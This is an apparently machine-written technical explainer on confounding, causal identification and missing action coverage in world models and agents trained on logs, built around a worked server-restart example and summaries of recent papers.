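# Confounding in world models learned from observational data and text

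## Predicting what follows an action and predicting what it causes

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation of an environment, often given an action. The environment may be a kitchen seen through a robot's camera, a web shop, or a company's servers. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce future observations and actions together. The paper also treats large language models as implicit world models. Their training text describes many events, actions and consequences, so predicting the next words can amount to predicting what an action led to.

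Most of these models learn from observational data, meaning records in which nobody assigned the actions at random or in order to learn from them. For example, engineers restarted a server because something seemed wrong with it, or doctors prescribed a drug because the patient was ill. Whatever prompted the action may also have affected what happened next. This is called confounding, and it makes what usually follows an action in the records differ from what the action causes.

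The distinction between what follows an action and what the action causes matters to anyone deciding whether an AI system may carry out a plan it has written. A world model can forecast what the plan would do before anything irreversible happens. But the reviewer needs to know the effect of carrying out the plan, and a model can predict the records of past actions almost perfectly without predicting that effect correctly.

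World models differ in whether they take the current action as an input. In Zhu's definitions, an action-conditioned model estimates p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the history h of earlier observations and actions and the current action a. An action-unconditioned, or action-free, model estimates p(o′ | h), as a video predictor does when its training clips don't record the actions taken. Such a model averages over the behaviour in its data. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that this averaging leaves an error that no amount of training can remove. This minimum error equals the information that the action carries about the outcome, and it is zero only if all the candidate actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

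A model that receives the action as an input may still ignore it. Suppose the behaviour policy, the usually unknown rule behind the actions in the data, nearly always picks the same action in a given situation. The model can then fit the data by predicting that action's usual outcome whatever action it receives. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this as action-conditioned prediction degenerating into behaviour prediction. It happens because the data contain too few alternative actions, which statisticians call a lack of positivity. Confounding is a separate problem that can occur even when the data contain plenty of every action and the model makes full use of its action input.

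### A restart that looks harmful

Suppose a company logs its server incidents. In 20% of them the server has a fault for which the log has no field. The engineers on call can usually tell, and they restart the server in 90% of the faulty cases and 10% of the others. With a fault, the risk of an outage is 0.8 if nobody restarts and 0.4 after a restart. Without a fault it is 0.05 and 0.02. A restart therefore lowers the risk in both kinds of incident. Ten thousand incidents would look like this, on average:

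| Server | Engineers' choice | Incidents | Outage risk | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Restart | 1,800 | 0.40 | 720 |
| Faulty | No restart | 200 | 0.80 | 160 |
| Sound | Restart | 800 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Sound | No restart | 7,200 | 0.05 | 360 |

The log shows only the restarts and the outages, so a model that learns from it pools the faulty and the sound servers:

P(outage | restart) = (720 + 16) / 2,600 = 0.283

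P(outage | no restart) = (160 + 360) / 7,400 = 0.070

Outages follow restarts four times as often as they follow inaction. The reason is that 69% of the restarted servers were faulty, against under 3% of the servers that the engineers left alone. (An action-free model would give 0.126, the overall outage rate, for either proposal.)

The figure of 0.283 is correct as a prediction about the log. Someone who hears that an engineer has just restarted a server should expect trouble, because the restart is evidence of a fault. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) call a model's reliance on such associations a feature rather than a bug, because ignoring them would waste predictive information. But a reviewer would be wrong to read 0.283 as the risk of approving a restart. If an AI system proposes restarts by its own rule, without knowing what the engineers knew about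 the fault, its proposal is not evidence of a fault. A model that treats its own proposals as evidence makes an error known in the literature as self-delusion.

### Setting an action from outside

The reviewer's question needs a notation of its own, and the standard one comes from structural causal models. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four components: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from other variables in V and from some of U; and a probability distribution over U. For the servers, the functions are

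fault ← f₁(U₁)

restart ← f₂(fault, U₂)

outage ← f₃(fault, restart, U₃)

The arrow means one-way assignment. The background terms stand for everything else that varies, such as which engineer is on duty.

An intervention, written do(a), sets the action to a regardless of the causes that would normally lead to it. In the model, do(restart) replaces the second line with "restart ← yes" and leaves the other two functions and the distribution of U unchanged. Conditioning on a restart, by contrast, keeps all three functions and selects the incidents in which a restart occurred. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading predicts the boiler pressure very well, but forcing the needle to zero does not change that pressure.

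After the replacement, the fault no longer influences who gets a restart, so 20% of the restarted servers are faulty, the same share as among all incidents:

P(outage | do(restart)) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096

P(outage | do(no restart)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

Restarting cuts the risk by about ten percentage points, but in the log it appears to raise the risk by twenty-one. With enough incidents, an experiment that assigned restarts by coin toss would show the ten-point reduction, which is the treatment effect.

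The problem is a hidden confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that is missing from the model's inputs. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to information that the past decision-maker may have had but the dataset lacks, since recording every relevant factor is expensive and sometimes impossible. Logs of skilled people at work should be especially prone to this, because much of their skill lies in noticing things nobody writes down.

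The bias can also make a harmful action look beneficial. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, survival is 0.74 among patients who took a drug and 0.32 among those who did not. Yet survival would be 0.25 if everyone received the drug and 0.40 if no one did. The physicians had prescribed it mostly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, who were likely to live anyway and whom the drug helps. Survival under the physicians' own practice is 0.44, higher than under either blanket rule. So the people in the records may have chosen well and had good results even when extending their action to everyone would do harm.

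### Recording the fault

Now let the company add a field for the fault. The log then contains all four rows of the table, and a model can learn the outage risk for each combination of fault and action. To get from those risks to the effect of a restart it has to average them with the right weights:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

This is the back-door formula, where y is the outcome, a the action and z the confounder. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) derives it for an example in which y is recovery, a is taking a drug and z is gender. The formula weights the separate recovery rates of men and women who took the drug by the shares of men and women in the whole population. Using only passive records, it gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.096 for the restart, and the corresponding sum for inaction is 0.20.

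The ordinary conditional probability is a weighted average of the same two risks. Its weights are P(z | a), the shares of faulty and sound servers among those the engineers restarted, which were 0.69 and 0.31. The correction changes only these weights, to 0.2 and 0.8. In general, z may be a set of variables. It must block every path that runs from the action back through its causes to the outcome, and it must not include consequences of the action, such as the server's temperature an hour after the restart.

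Statisticians call this step identification, which means showing that the available data, under stated assumptions, are enough to compute the effect of an intervention. Yu sets out three conditions under which the recorded conditional probability, given the history and the action, equals the interventional one. Consistency requires that a logged restart had the same outcome that an intervention to restart would have produced. It fails if "restart" in the log covers both a clean reboot and pulling the plug. Exchangeability requires that, among incidents with the same recorded history, the choice of action is independent of how the server would fare under either action. The original log violates this condition because, among incidents that look alike, the restarted servers were in worse condition. The third condition, positivity, holds in the example.

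Exchangeability is harder to check than the other conditions. In Pearl's three-variable graph, an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the graph implies no independence that data could contradict. The result depends on the assumption that z is the only common cause of the action and the outcome. If the engineers also restarted servers more often under heavy traffic, and heavy traffic itself brought servers down, adjusting for the fault would leave some of the bias, and no one could detect it from the log.

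### Why a longer log does not help

A second company's servers have no hidden fault. Its engineers restart them in 26% of incidents, for reasons unrelated to the servers' condition, and their restart procedure raises the risk of an outage from 0.070 to 0.283. This company's log has the same frequencies as the first company's original log. In both, 7.4% of incidents have a restart and an outage, 5.2% have an outage without a restart, and the frequencies of incidents without an outage also match. A billion more entries from each company would make the estimates of these four frequencies more precise, but they wouldn't reveal that restarts prevent outages at the first company and cause them at the second.

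A model that fits either log perfectly therefore makes the same predictions for both, and it passes a test on held-out entries from both. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes it as a standard evaluation error to treat the likelihood a model gives to observed continuations as evidence about interventions. A better training objective does not help either. Pearl argues that a system that optimises some property of the observed data alone, with or without cross-validation, can answer only questions about association.

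At the first company, refusing a restart adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an outage, and at the second, approving one adds 21. A reviewer who has only the log and does not know which company it came from can hedge by approving about a third of the time, but this still adds 7 points to the risk on average at either company. Yu proves more generally that, for a family of environments with two actions, every learner restricted to observational data does worse than the best policy in at least one environment, even with unlimited data. The outcomes of a single informative intervention can remove this loss.

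Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call conventional model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" when an unobserved context influences the recorded actions, because the learned transitions and rewards differ from those a new policy would encounter. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study systems in which language models operate several software modules. They prove that under such confounding, even the best observational predictor has a positive error when predicting the results of interventions.

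### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns how likely one thing is given that we observe another, such as how likely an outage is given that someone restarted the server. Intervention concerns what an action would cause, such as how likely an outage is if we restart the server ourselves. The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether a restart would have prevented an outage on a server that nobody restarted. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions typically look forward, while counterfactual ones look back at events that have already occurred. Designers of language model benchmarks have used the three levels to sort their questions.

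Answers at a higher level settle questions at lower levels, but generally not the other way around. The two companies illustrate a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that for any structural causal model, there is another that generates exactly the same observations but gives a different effect for some intervention. Causal inference from logs is still possible, as the back-door formula shows, but the missing premise has to come from outside the logs, such as from knowledge of what the engineers looked at or from an experiment.

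Experiments in turn leave most counterfactual questions open. Kaddour and colleagues describe three steps for computing a counterfactual: inferring the background conditions from what happened in the case, replacing the function for the action, and running the model again under the inferred conditions. Suppose the engineers did nothing and the server went down. In the table, 160 of 520 such servers were faulty, or 31%. Whether a restart would have saved this one depends on how chance enters the third function, and at least two versions agree with everything so far. In one, each incident has a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which stays the same with or without a restart, and the server fails if the number is below its risk under the action taken. A restart would then have saved half of the faulty servers and three fifths of the sound ones, or 57% in all. In the other version, a new number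 is drawn when the server is restarted, so a restart would have saved 60% of the faulty servers and 98% of the sound ones, or 86% in all.

Both versions produce the same log, with or without the fault field, and the same results in every randomised trial of restarts. Choosing between 57% and 86% therefore requires knowing how a restart acts on a failing server. A reviewer deciding on the next restart doesn't need to know this, because the risk is 0.096 with a restart and 0.20 without one in both versions. However, an investigator does need to know it to judge whether last month's outage was the fault of the engineer who left the server running.

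## Finding out how the recorded actions were chosen

A log alone is not enough to tell whether restarts prevent outages or cause them, so anyone who builds or judges a world model has to find out how the actions in its data were chosen. For each recorded action, they need to know who or what chose it, what information the chooser had at the time, and which parts of that information are missing from the model's inputs.

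Information missing from the log causes bias only if it influenced the choice of action and is also related to the outcome other than through that action. For example, an engineer may restart servers before going off shift, and the log may not record when shifts end. This causes bias only if servers also tend to fail at the end of shifts.

### Who chose, and what they could see

The restarts in a server log often come from several sources, such as engineers, a script that acts when memory use crosses a limit, and a weekly maintenance schedule. The script's code shows which data it used, so a model given the same memory readings has all the information behind the script's restarts. The scheduled restarts don't depend on a server's condition, so they are close to randomly assigned. Only the engineers could have noticed a fault that the log has no field for. If the log records the source of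 each restart, an analyst can compare servers that look alike in every recorded respect. If outcomes are worse after the engineers' restarts than after the scheduled ones, that suggests the engineers were responding to something unrecorded.

With expert demonstrations, the recorded action may differ from the one the expert chose. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing. Airline staff set profit margins knowing about seasonal patterns and outside events that are not in the dataset. The recorded prices also depend on operating costs, which the staff did not know when they set the margins.

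Shao and colleagues treat the two kinds of hidden cause differently. A model given the history of earlier states and actions can partly infer what the staff knew. To remove the hidden noise caused by the costs, the method uses older history as an instrument, meaning a variable that helps predict the current situation, is independent of the noise, and affects the action only through that situation. This requires the noise to be added to the expert's chosen action and to become independent of its earlier values after a known number of steps. The longer that takes, the older the history has to be, and the less well it predicts the current situation. The method recovers the expert's average choice given the history but doesn't estimate the effects of that choice.

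When AI agents operate several software modules, events in their traces can have a common cause in a module that the model doesn't observe. Song and Cai describe an agent that often observes a payment update followed by a shipment and learns the sequence accurately, yet mispredicts what happens when it changes the payment record. This would happen if, for instance, a fraud check triggered both the payment update and the shipment, because marking an order as paid would then not get it shipped.

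Companies also tune language models on the results of texts they have published. In this case, the text is the action. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because the hosts who chose the word were charging less. A model tuned on the bookings without the prices could learn to call a luxury property affordable.

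### The error that a hidden cause leaves

Song and Cai calculate how much error such a hidden cause adds. Suppose an agent acts on module k, and a model that has learned the observational data perfectly predicts the next state of module j. The model's expected squared error under intervention has two parts. The first is the variation of the outcome around its true interventional mean, which no predictor can remove. The second is the squared distance between that mean and the model's prediction, which is the observational mean. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The total error is therefore at least as large as the second part, which is positive whenever the two means differ.

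When all relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, this gives

error under intervention ≥ γ² ‖V_j μ_shift‖²

Here γ is the strength of the hidden cause, V_j describes how that cause enters the state of module j, and double bars denote a vector's length. μ_shift is the change in the hidden cause's average value when someone imposes the action instead of observing it in the records. The bound is zero if the hidden cause is inactive, or if seeing the action gives no information about it. In the restart example, the share of faulty servers shifts by 0.49, and a fault adds 0.38 to the outage risk after a restart. Their product, 0.19, is the whole difference between 0.283 and 0.096.

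In a synthetic system, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's mean squared error from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The size of the increase depends on the simulation's other settings, so it does not predict the error in a real system. A more useful result for an audit is that the gap between the two models fell from 0.254 to 0.132 as an observed variable became a better proxy for the hidden cause. Partial information therefore helps, and a server log that includes the engineers' chat messages may be much better than one without them, even if nobody explicitly recorded the fault.

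The error also carries over to downstream modules. In the linear case, its size at module j depends on the total effect T, which is the product of the effects along each causal path from module k to module j, summed over all paths. The extra squared error is γ² ‖T V_k μ_shift‖². Suppose the prediction for a payment module is off by 1. A path with effects of 2 and 1.5 turns this into an error of 3 downstream, and a path with effects of 0.5 and 0.4 reduces it to 0.2. Two paths with total effects of 0.8 and −0.8 cancel, so the downstream prediction is right although the upstream one is wrong. A test that checks only the final state would miss such an error. Longer chains tended to be worse in the simulations, but not consistently. The gap was 3.392 at a depth of one module, 3.314 at six and 4.239 at eight.

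### Causal confusion in imitators

A related problem affects imitators, which are models that learn to act by predicting what an expert would do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from a camera inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Since the light accompanies braking in the demonstrations, the model can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. When the model drives, the light comes on only if the model has already braked, so it never starts to brake. The same model trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

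More information can thus make an imitator worse. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one imitator received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not:

| Inputs | Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
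| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The imitator that was given history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues produced the same pattern in Pong by displaying the previous action on the screen.

Their remedy is to intervene on the imitator's inputs. They train one network with random masks that each hide some of the n input variables, so the network contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. To find the right mask, they either ask the expert what to do in states where the masked policies disagree most, or let the policies act and compare their total rewards. On two simple control tasks, letting the policies act identified the true causes within tens of episodes. It also helped on three Atari games, where asking the expert did not. All of these tests used deliberately added distractors, and the method worked less well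 when a single input variable mixed several features of the scene.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the features need not be separate, and apply the search to a simulated two-armed robot. The robot learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other with six irrelevant cubes in view. When the researchers removed the irrelevant cubes, a standard policy's success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.23, while the policy with the best mask achieved 0.82. A policy with a random mask reached 0.48, so the search accounts for only part of the gain. A standard policy trained on scenes with varying numbers of cubes reached 0.91, but it needed additional demonstrations and training scenes that resembled the test.

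Another approach is to record what the expert looks at. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of people playing Atari games and driving in a simulator, and trained imitators to attend to the same parts of the image. The improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than that of the next best method in Atari and 76% larger in driving. The method assumes that irrelevant objects do not attract the expert's gaze, which the paper admits is not always true. For an audit, gaze is unusually direct evidence of what the expert used, but it does not show what the expert heard or remembered.

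### Why a predictor of consequences needs a different remedy

Causal confusion arises when a model that imitates an expert relies on a recorded input the expert did not use, so hiding that input helps. Hiding more inputs can only worsen confounding in a model that predicts the consequences of actions, because that confounding arises when the model lacks an input the expert did use. Such a model should take the dashboard light into account if it was on before the decision, since it indicates that the car was already braking, but not if it came on afterwards as a consequence of the action.

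The two problems also differ in whether more data helps. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, imitators with the misleading input sometimes caught up when they had many more demonstrations, but others never did. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the bias from a hidden cause, as in the example of the two server companies.

Recent robotics work has weakened the case for withholding history from imitators. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether robot policies copy their own past actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on expert demonstrations and then on the learned policy's runs, and divided the expert's prediction error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's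 are. Older policies trained by regression scored above 1. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, scored far below 1, so they made too little use of the past. Training long-history diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their average success rate.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) then trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They found that long histories do much less harm than earlier papers had reported, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. When policies with long histories failed, it was usually in handling the object, and those that completed the movements generally remembered what the task required. The researchers suspect overfitting to small datasets, and note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion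 policies. The brake-light failure is therefore worth testing for in a current robot policy, but a long history alone is not evidence of it.

### Language models tuned on observed outcomes

Loghmani tested whether language models pick up confounded signals from published texts, using answers from the website Academia Stack Exchange. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the result. A model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, close to the one in seven expected from the data. A model trained to prefer higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%, so the training amplified a phrase that had no effect on the scores.

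A second test measured how much a model can still learn from such data. The news site Upworthy had run randomised tests of alternative headlines. Loghmani trained one model on the full comparisons and another on a single headline from each test, which is all an ordinary historical log would contain. On new randomised comparisons, the first model scored an AUC of 0.82 and the second 0.74. AUC measures how well a model ranks the better headline above the worse one, and 0.5 is chance. The second model was also trained on only about 26% of the headlines, so confounding may not explain the whole gap.

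Held-out historical data were a poor guide here too. Choosing the regularisation strength using them gave 18,000, whereas using the randomised comparisons gave 50,000. At the higher strength, the model's predictions followed the monthly ups and downs in the site's average click-through rate less closely.

Loghmani's proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a recorded confounder contributed to each outcome and subtracts that contribution before training. In a simulation, a headline's performance y was its sentiment s plus 0.1 times the popularity p of its topic, plus noise. In one version p was unrelated to s. In the other, p fell by 10.5 for each unit of s, so that y changed by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 per unit, and positive headlines appeared slightly harmful. The average sentiment of the headlines that the trained models wrote was as follows:

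| Training signal | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity falls with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Observed performance | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed performance, with popularity in the input text | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Observed performance, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |

In the harder version, giving the model the popularity score barely helped. Recording a confounder and giving it to the model may therefore not be enough in practice, because training may not separate its effect from that of the action. DeconfoundLM did separate the two effects, but the simulation suited it because the confounder was recorded and its effect was simply added to that of the headline. The method cannot correct for unrecorded confounders.

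### Agents that learn from their own actions

Confounding is absent if the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, or if the actions were chosen at random. An agent trained on its own actions might seem to meet the first condition automatically, since no outside expert used private knowledge to choose them.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a world model learned from an agent's own records leads it to plan badly. An agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent sees which bear it has met, but its world model predicts the reward from the starting point and the planned actions alone. A plan to visit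 the forest and hug whichever bear is there has an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But if the agent has so far hugged 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies, the average reward after a hug in its records is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925. An agent planning with the learned model would therefore go to the forest even if it could get a reward of 0.6 by staying at home. It should stay at home, because even an agent that checks the bear first averages only 0.5 in the forest.

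The type of bear is a hidden confounder even though the agent saw it every time. The same problem can affect MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind whose model predicts several steps ahead without the observations that arrive in between. Kaddour and colleagues write that such a model is not robust to changes in the behaviour policy. The problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, where the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows.

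A language-model agent can have this problem when its world model learns from shortened traces. If the agent issues refunds after reading customers' complaints and the trace keeps only the tool calls, the model's training data omits the complaints that prompted the refunds. Song and Cai's proposed method treats each action an agent executes as "intervention-like evidence" and checks whether the same response follows repeatedly, but repetition does not rule out confounding if the same hidden cause prompts the action each time.

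Agents have an advantage over human experts because their builders can record how they choose. Making the agent act at random would remove the confounding, but a random agent would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model a variable that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, such as the probabilities from which the agent draws its action. Once these are known, the draw is pure chance. In the forest, the model would learn that the probability of a hug is 0.95 on half of the visits, when a hug brings a reward of 1, and 0.05 on the other half, when it brings −0.5. Averaging over the two halves gives the correct value of 0.25.

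Some papers on agents use "confounding" for a different problem. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, describe a self-driving car that accelerates near its starting point and brakes near its destination, so a model may wrongly associate braking with large gains in position. The car's position influences both the action and the next state, but the model receives the position as an input. Enough driving data with both actions at every position would therefore correct this error, but it would not correct an error due to a hidden cause.

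The system that Liang and colleagues built also stores the probability density with which the agent chose each action. With such records, an estimate can be corrected by weighting each action in inverse proportion to its probability. In the forest, a hug with probability 0.05 would count 19 times as much as one with probability 0.95. The estimate would again be 0.25 on average, but it would depend heavily on the few occasions when the agent hugged a grizzly.

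## Checking whether the data contain the proposed action

If the agent in the forest had never hugged a grizzly, weighting could not have corrected its estimate, because there would be no such record to weight. Positivity is the condition that rules this out. For each action a that someone wants to evaluate, and each situation x that can occur, it requires

P(a | x) > 0

where P(a | x) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes a in x. Many statistical methods need a stricter version, called strict overlap, in which this probability stays above some fixed number such as 0.01.

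Positivity can fail even when every confounder is recorded. Suppose the first server company's log records whether a server is faulty, which is the only confounder, but its engineers never restart a sound server. The back-door formula uses the outage risk of sound servers after a restart, and the log contains no such case. The faulty servers contribute 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 to the overall risk. The sound ones could contribute anything from 0 to 0.8, so P(outage | do(restart)) lies between 0.08 and 0.88.

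### The range that the log allows

The same reasoning gives limits for the company's original log, which has no fault field, without any assumption about how the engineers chose. They restarted the server in 2,600 of 10,000 incidents, and 736 of those ended in an outage. Nobody knows what a restart would have done in the other 7,400. If it would have prevented an outage in all of them, the risk under do(restart) is 0.074. If it would have led to an outage in all of them, the risk is 0.074 + 0.74 = 0.814. In general,

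P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + 1 − P(a)

The width of this range is 1 − P(a), the share of incidents in which nobody took the action. A longer log with the same proportions does not narrow it. For an action that nobody ever took, such as reinstalling the operating system, the range runs from 0 to 1.

For inaction, the limits are 0.052 and 0.312. The effect of restarting on the risk therefore lies between −0.238 and +0.762. With only two possible actions, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. The true effects at the two companies, −0.104 and +0.213, fall inside it.

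### Why gaps are the normal case

Recording more about each situation is the usual defence against confounding, but it makes positivity less plausible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the action becomes more predictable as the analyst adds covariates, the recorded features of a situation. Suppose engineers look at ten independent warning signs, each of which triples the odds of a restart if present and divides them by three if absent. Starting from even odds, a server with none of the signs has a 1 in 59,050 chance of a restart. A log of 10,000 incidents would almost certainly contain no restart of such a server. The engineers' chat messages could reveal the hidden fault, but they also make the action more predictable, and once a message reads "restarting it now", there are no comparable incidents without a restart.

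D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove that strict overlap limits how far the average covariates of the treated and untreated groups can differ, and that the limit tightens as the number of covariates grows. For strict overlap to hold with thousands of covariates, the servers that engineers restarted would have to look almost the same, on average, as those they left alone. This is unlikely when engineers have reasons for choosing which servers to restart. A world model can have this many covariates because its input may be an hour of video or a long transcript.

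Some gaps in the data come from rules. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) mentions clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients and advertising systems that show an advertisement only when set criteria are met. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fill these gaps, although it would fill gaps due to chance.

Coverage is also harder to check when actions are open-ended. An AI agent that writes shell commands or emails will rarely repeat an earlier action word for word. An analyst can therefore assess coverage only after grouping actions that should have the same effect, and the grouping may be wrong.

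### What connects an untried action to the recorded ones

To narrow the range for an untried action, an analyst has to assume something that links it to actions in the data. In the log where engineers restart only faulty servers, an analyst might assume that a restart never makes an outage more likely. Sound servers left alone have an outage risk of 0.05, so the upper limit drops from 0.88 to 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. The assumption fails if restarting a sound server can interrupt a database in the middle of a write, and the log can't show whether this happens because it contains no restarts of sound servers.

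Another possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar situations or actions have similar results. Suppose a script restarts servers only when memory use exceeds 80%, and the outage risk after a restart just above that level is 10%. If this risk changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of memory use, it lies between 5% and 15% at 70% memory use, and between 0 and 25% at 50%. The maximum rate of change is a guess, because the data contain no restarts below 80%. Smoothness often fails when physical contact is involved. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, note that when a robot's grasp is off by a centimetre, the object may tip over or slip away.

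Learned world models rely mostly on shared mechanisms, the assumption that actions work the same way in new situations as in recorded ones. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tests this in the video game Minecraft. The researchers gave their model, Dreamer 4, no action labels for two regions of the game, the Nether and the End. On two measures of image similarity, its predictions there still scored 76% and 80% as high as those of a model trained with all the labels, so knowledge of what the controls do largely carried over. The measures don't distinguish remaining errors in the scenery from those in the results of the actions.

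Engineers can calculate part of a proposed action's effect instead of assuming the model has learned it from the data. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) computes where the action will move the robot's joints and draws the result as a skeleton in the model's input images. The model then has to predict only how the surroundings respond. That prediction still depends on the response to an unfamiliar contact resembling responses in the training data. The paper also proves that planning with shared dynamics can transfer across tasks better than imitation, but in the proof the learner chooses its own exploration, which a model trained on other people's logs cannot do.

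### Choosing a bad policy with unlimited data

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out what happens when an estimator passes over the gaps. They study systems, such as recommenders, that observe a situation x, choose an action a and receive a reward r. To estimate how well a new policy π would do from the records of an old policy π₀, analysts often weight each recorded reward:

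estimated value of π = (1/n) Σ_i [π(a_i | x_i) / π₀(a_i | x_i)] r_i

The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one would take in the same situation. If the old policy never took an action in some situation, that action adds nothing to the sum there, so the formula in effect assigns it a reward of zero.

Whether that is harmful depends on where zero falls in the range of possible rewards. If rewards range from −1 to 0, as when an outage counts as −1 and no outage as 0, an action with no records gets the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which a good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose 60% of the bad policy's decisions are actions without records, each with a true reward of −1. The formula leaves out the −0.6 that these actions contribute, so the bad policy also scores −0.1. If slightly more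 of its decisions lacked records, it would score better than the good policy. This error is a bias, so it persists with unlimited data. By the paper's general theorem, the loss can be as large as the range of rewards multiplied by the largest share of unrecorded actions in any policy under consideration.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to forbid actions that the old policy never took in the same situation. This performed poorly in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments on image-classification and credit-card data, probably because it often excluded the best action. It also requires the system to recompute the old policy's probabilities before every decision. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend a milder restriction, which caps the share of a policy's decisions that may fall on unrecorded actions. This performed well in all the experiments, but someone has to choose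 the cap, and the unrecorded actions it allows remain unevaluated.

Extrapolation fills the gaps with a reward model's predictions. It worked well when the reward model was good, but performance fell substantially when the researchers withheld some of the model's input features, and the method has no safeguard against this. Tamano's variant uses readings from further back in time. Engineers may always restart a server that has raised an alarm, but among servers with the same readings an hour earlier, they will have restarted some and not others. Weighting by the earlier readings therefore avoids the gap. The method requires the reward model's error to be the same for all situations that share the earlier readings and the action. This is weaker than requiring the model to be right everywhere, but the requirement still applies to combinations of situation and action for which there are no outcomes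 to check.

Pessimism is common in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on fixed records. The crudest form assumes the lowest possible reward for every unrecorded action. A more refined form ranks actions by

predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ rejects good new actions along with bad ones, and a low λ lets through errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, add that pessimism fails if the actions have nothing in common, because records of one then carry no information about another. Their solution is to try the missing actions.

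A predictor can also abstain by reporting that the data provide no basis for a forecast. This avoids false confidence, but the reviewer still has to decide, and refusing the action can do harm too, as it does at the first server company. Abstaining and penalising uncertainty both depend on noticing that the data lack the proposed action.

### World models that have mostly seen success

Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, so they contain few failed actions. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) warns that models trained on such datasets may overrate unfamiliar actions and make a poor robot policy look successful.

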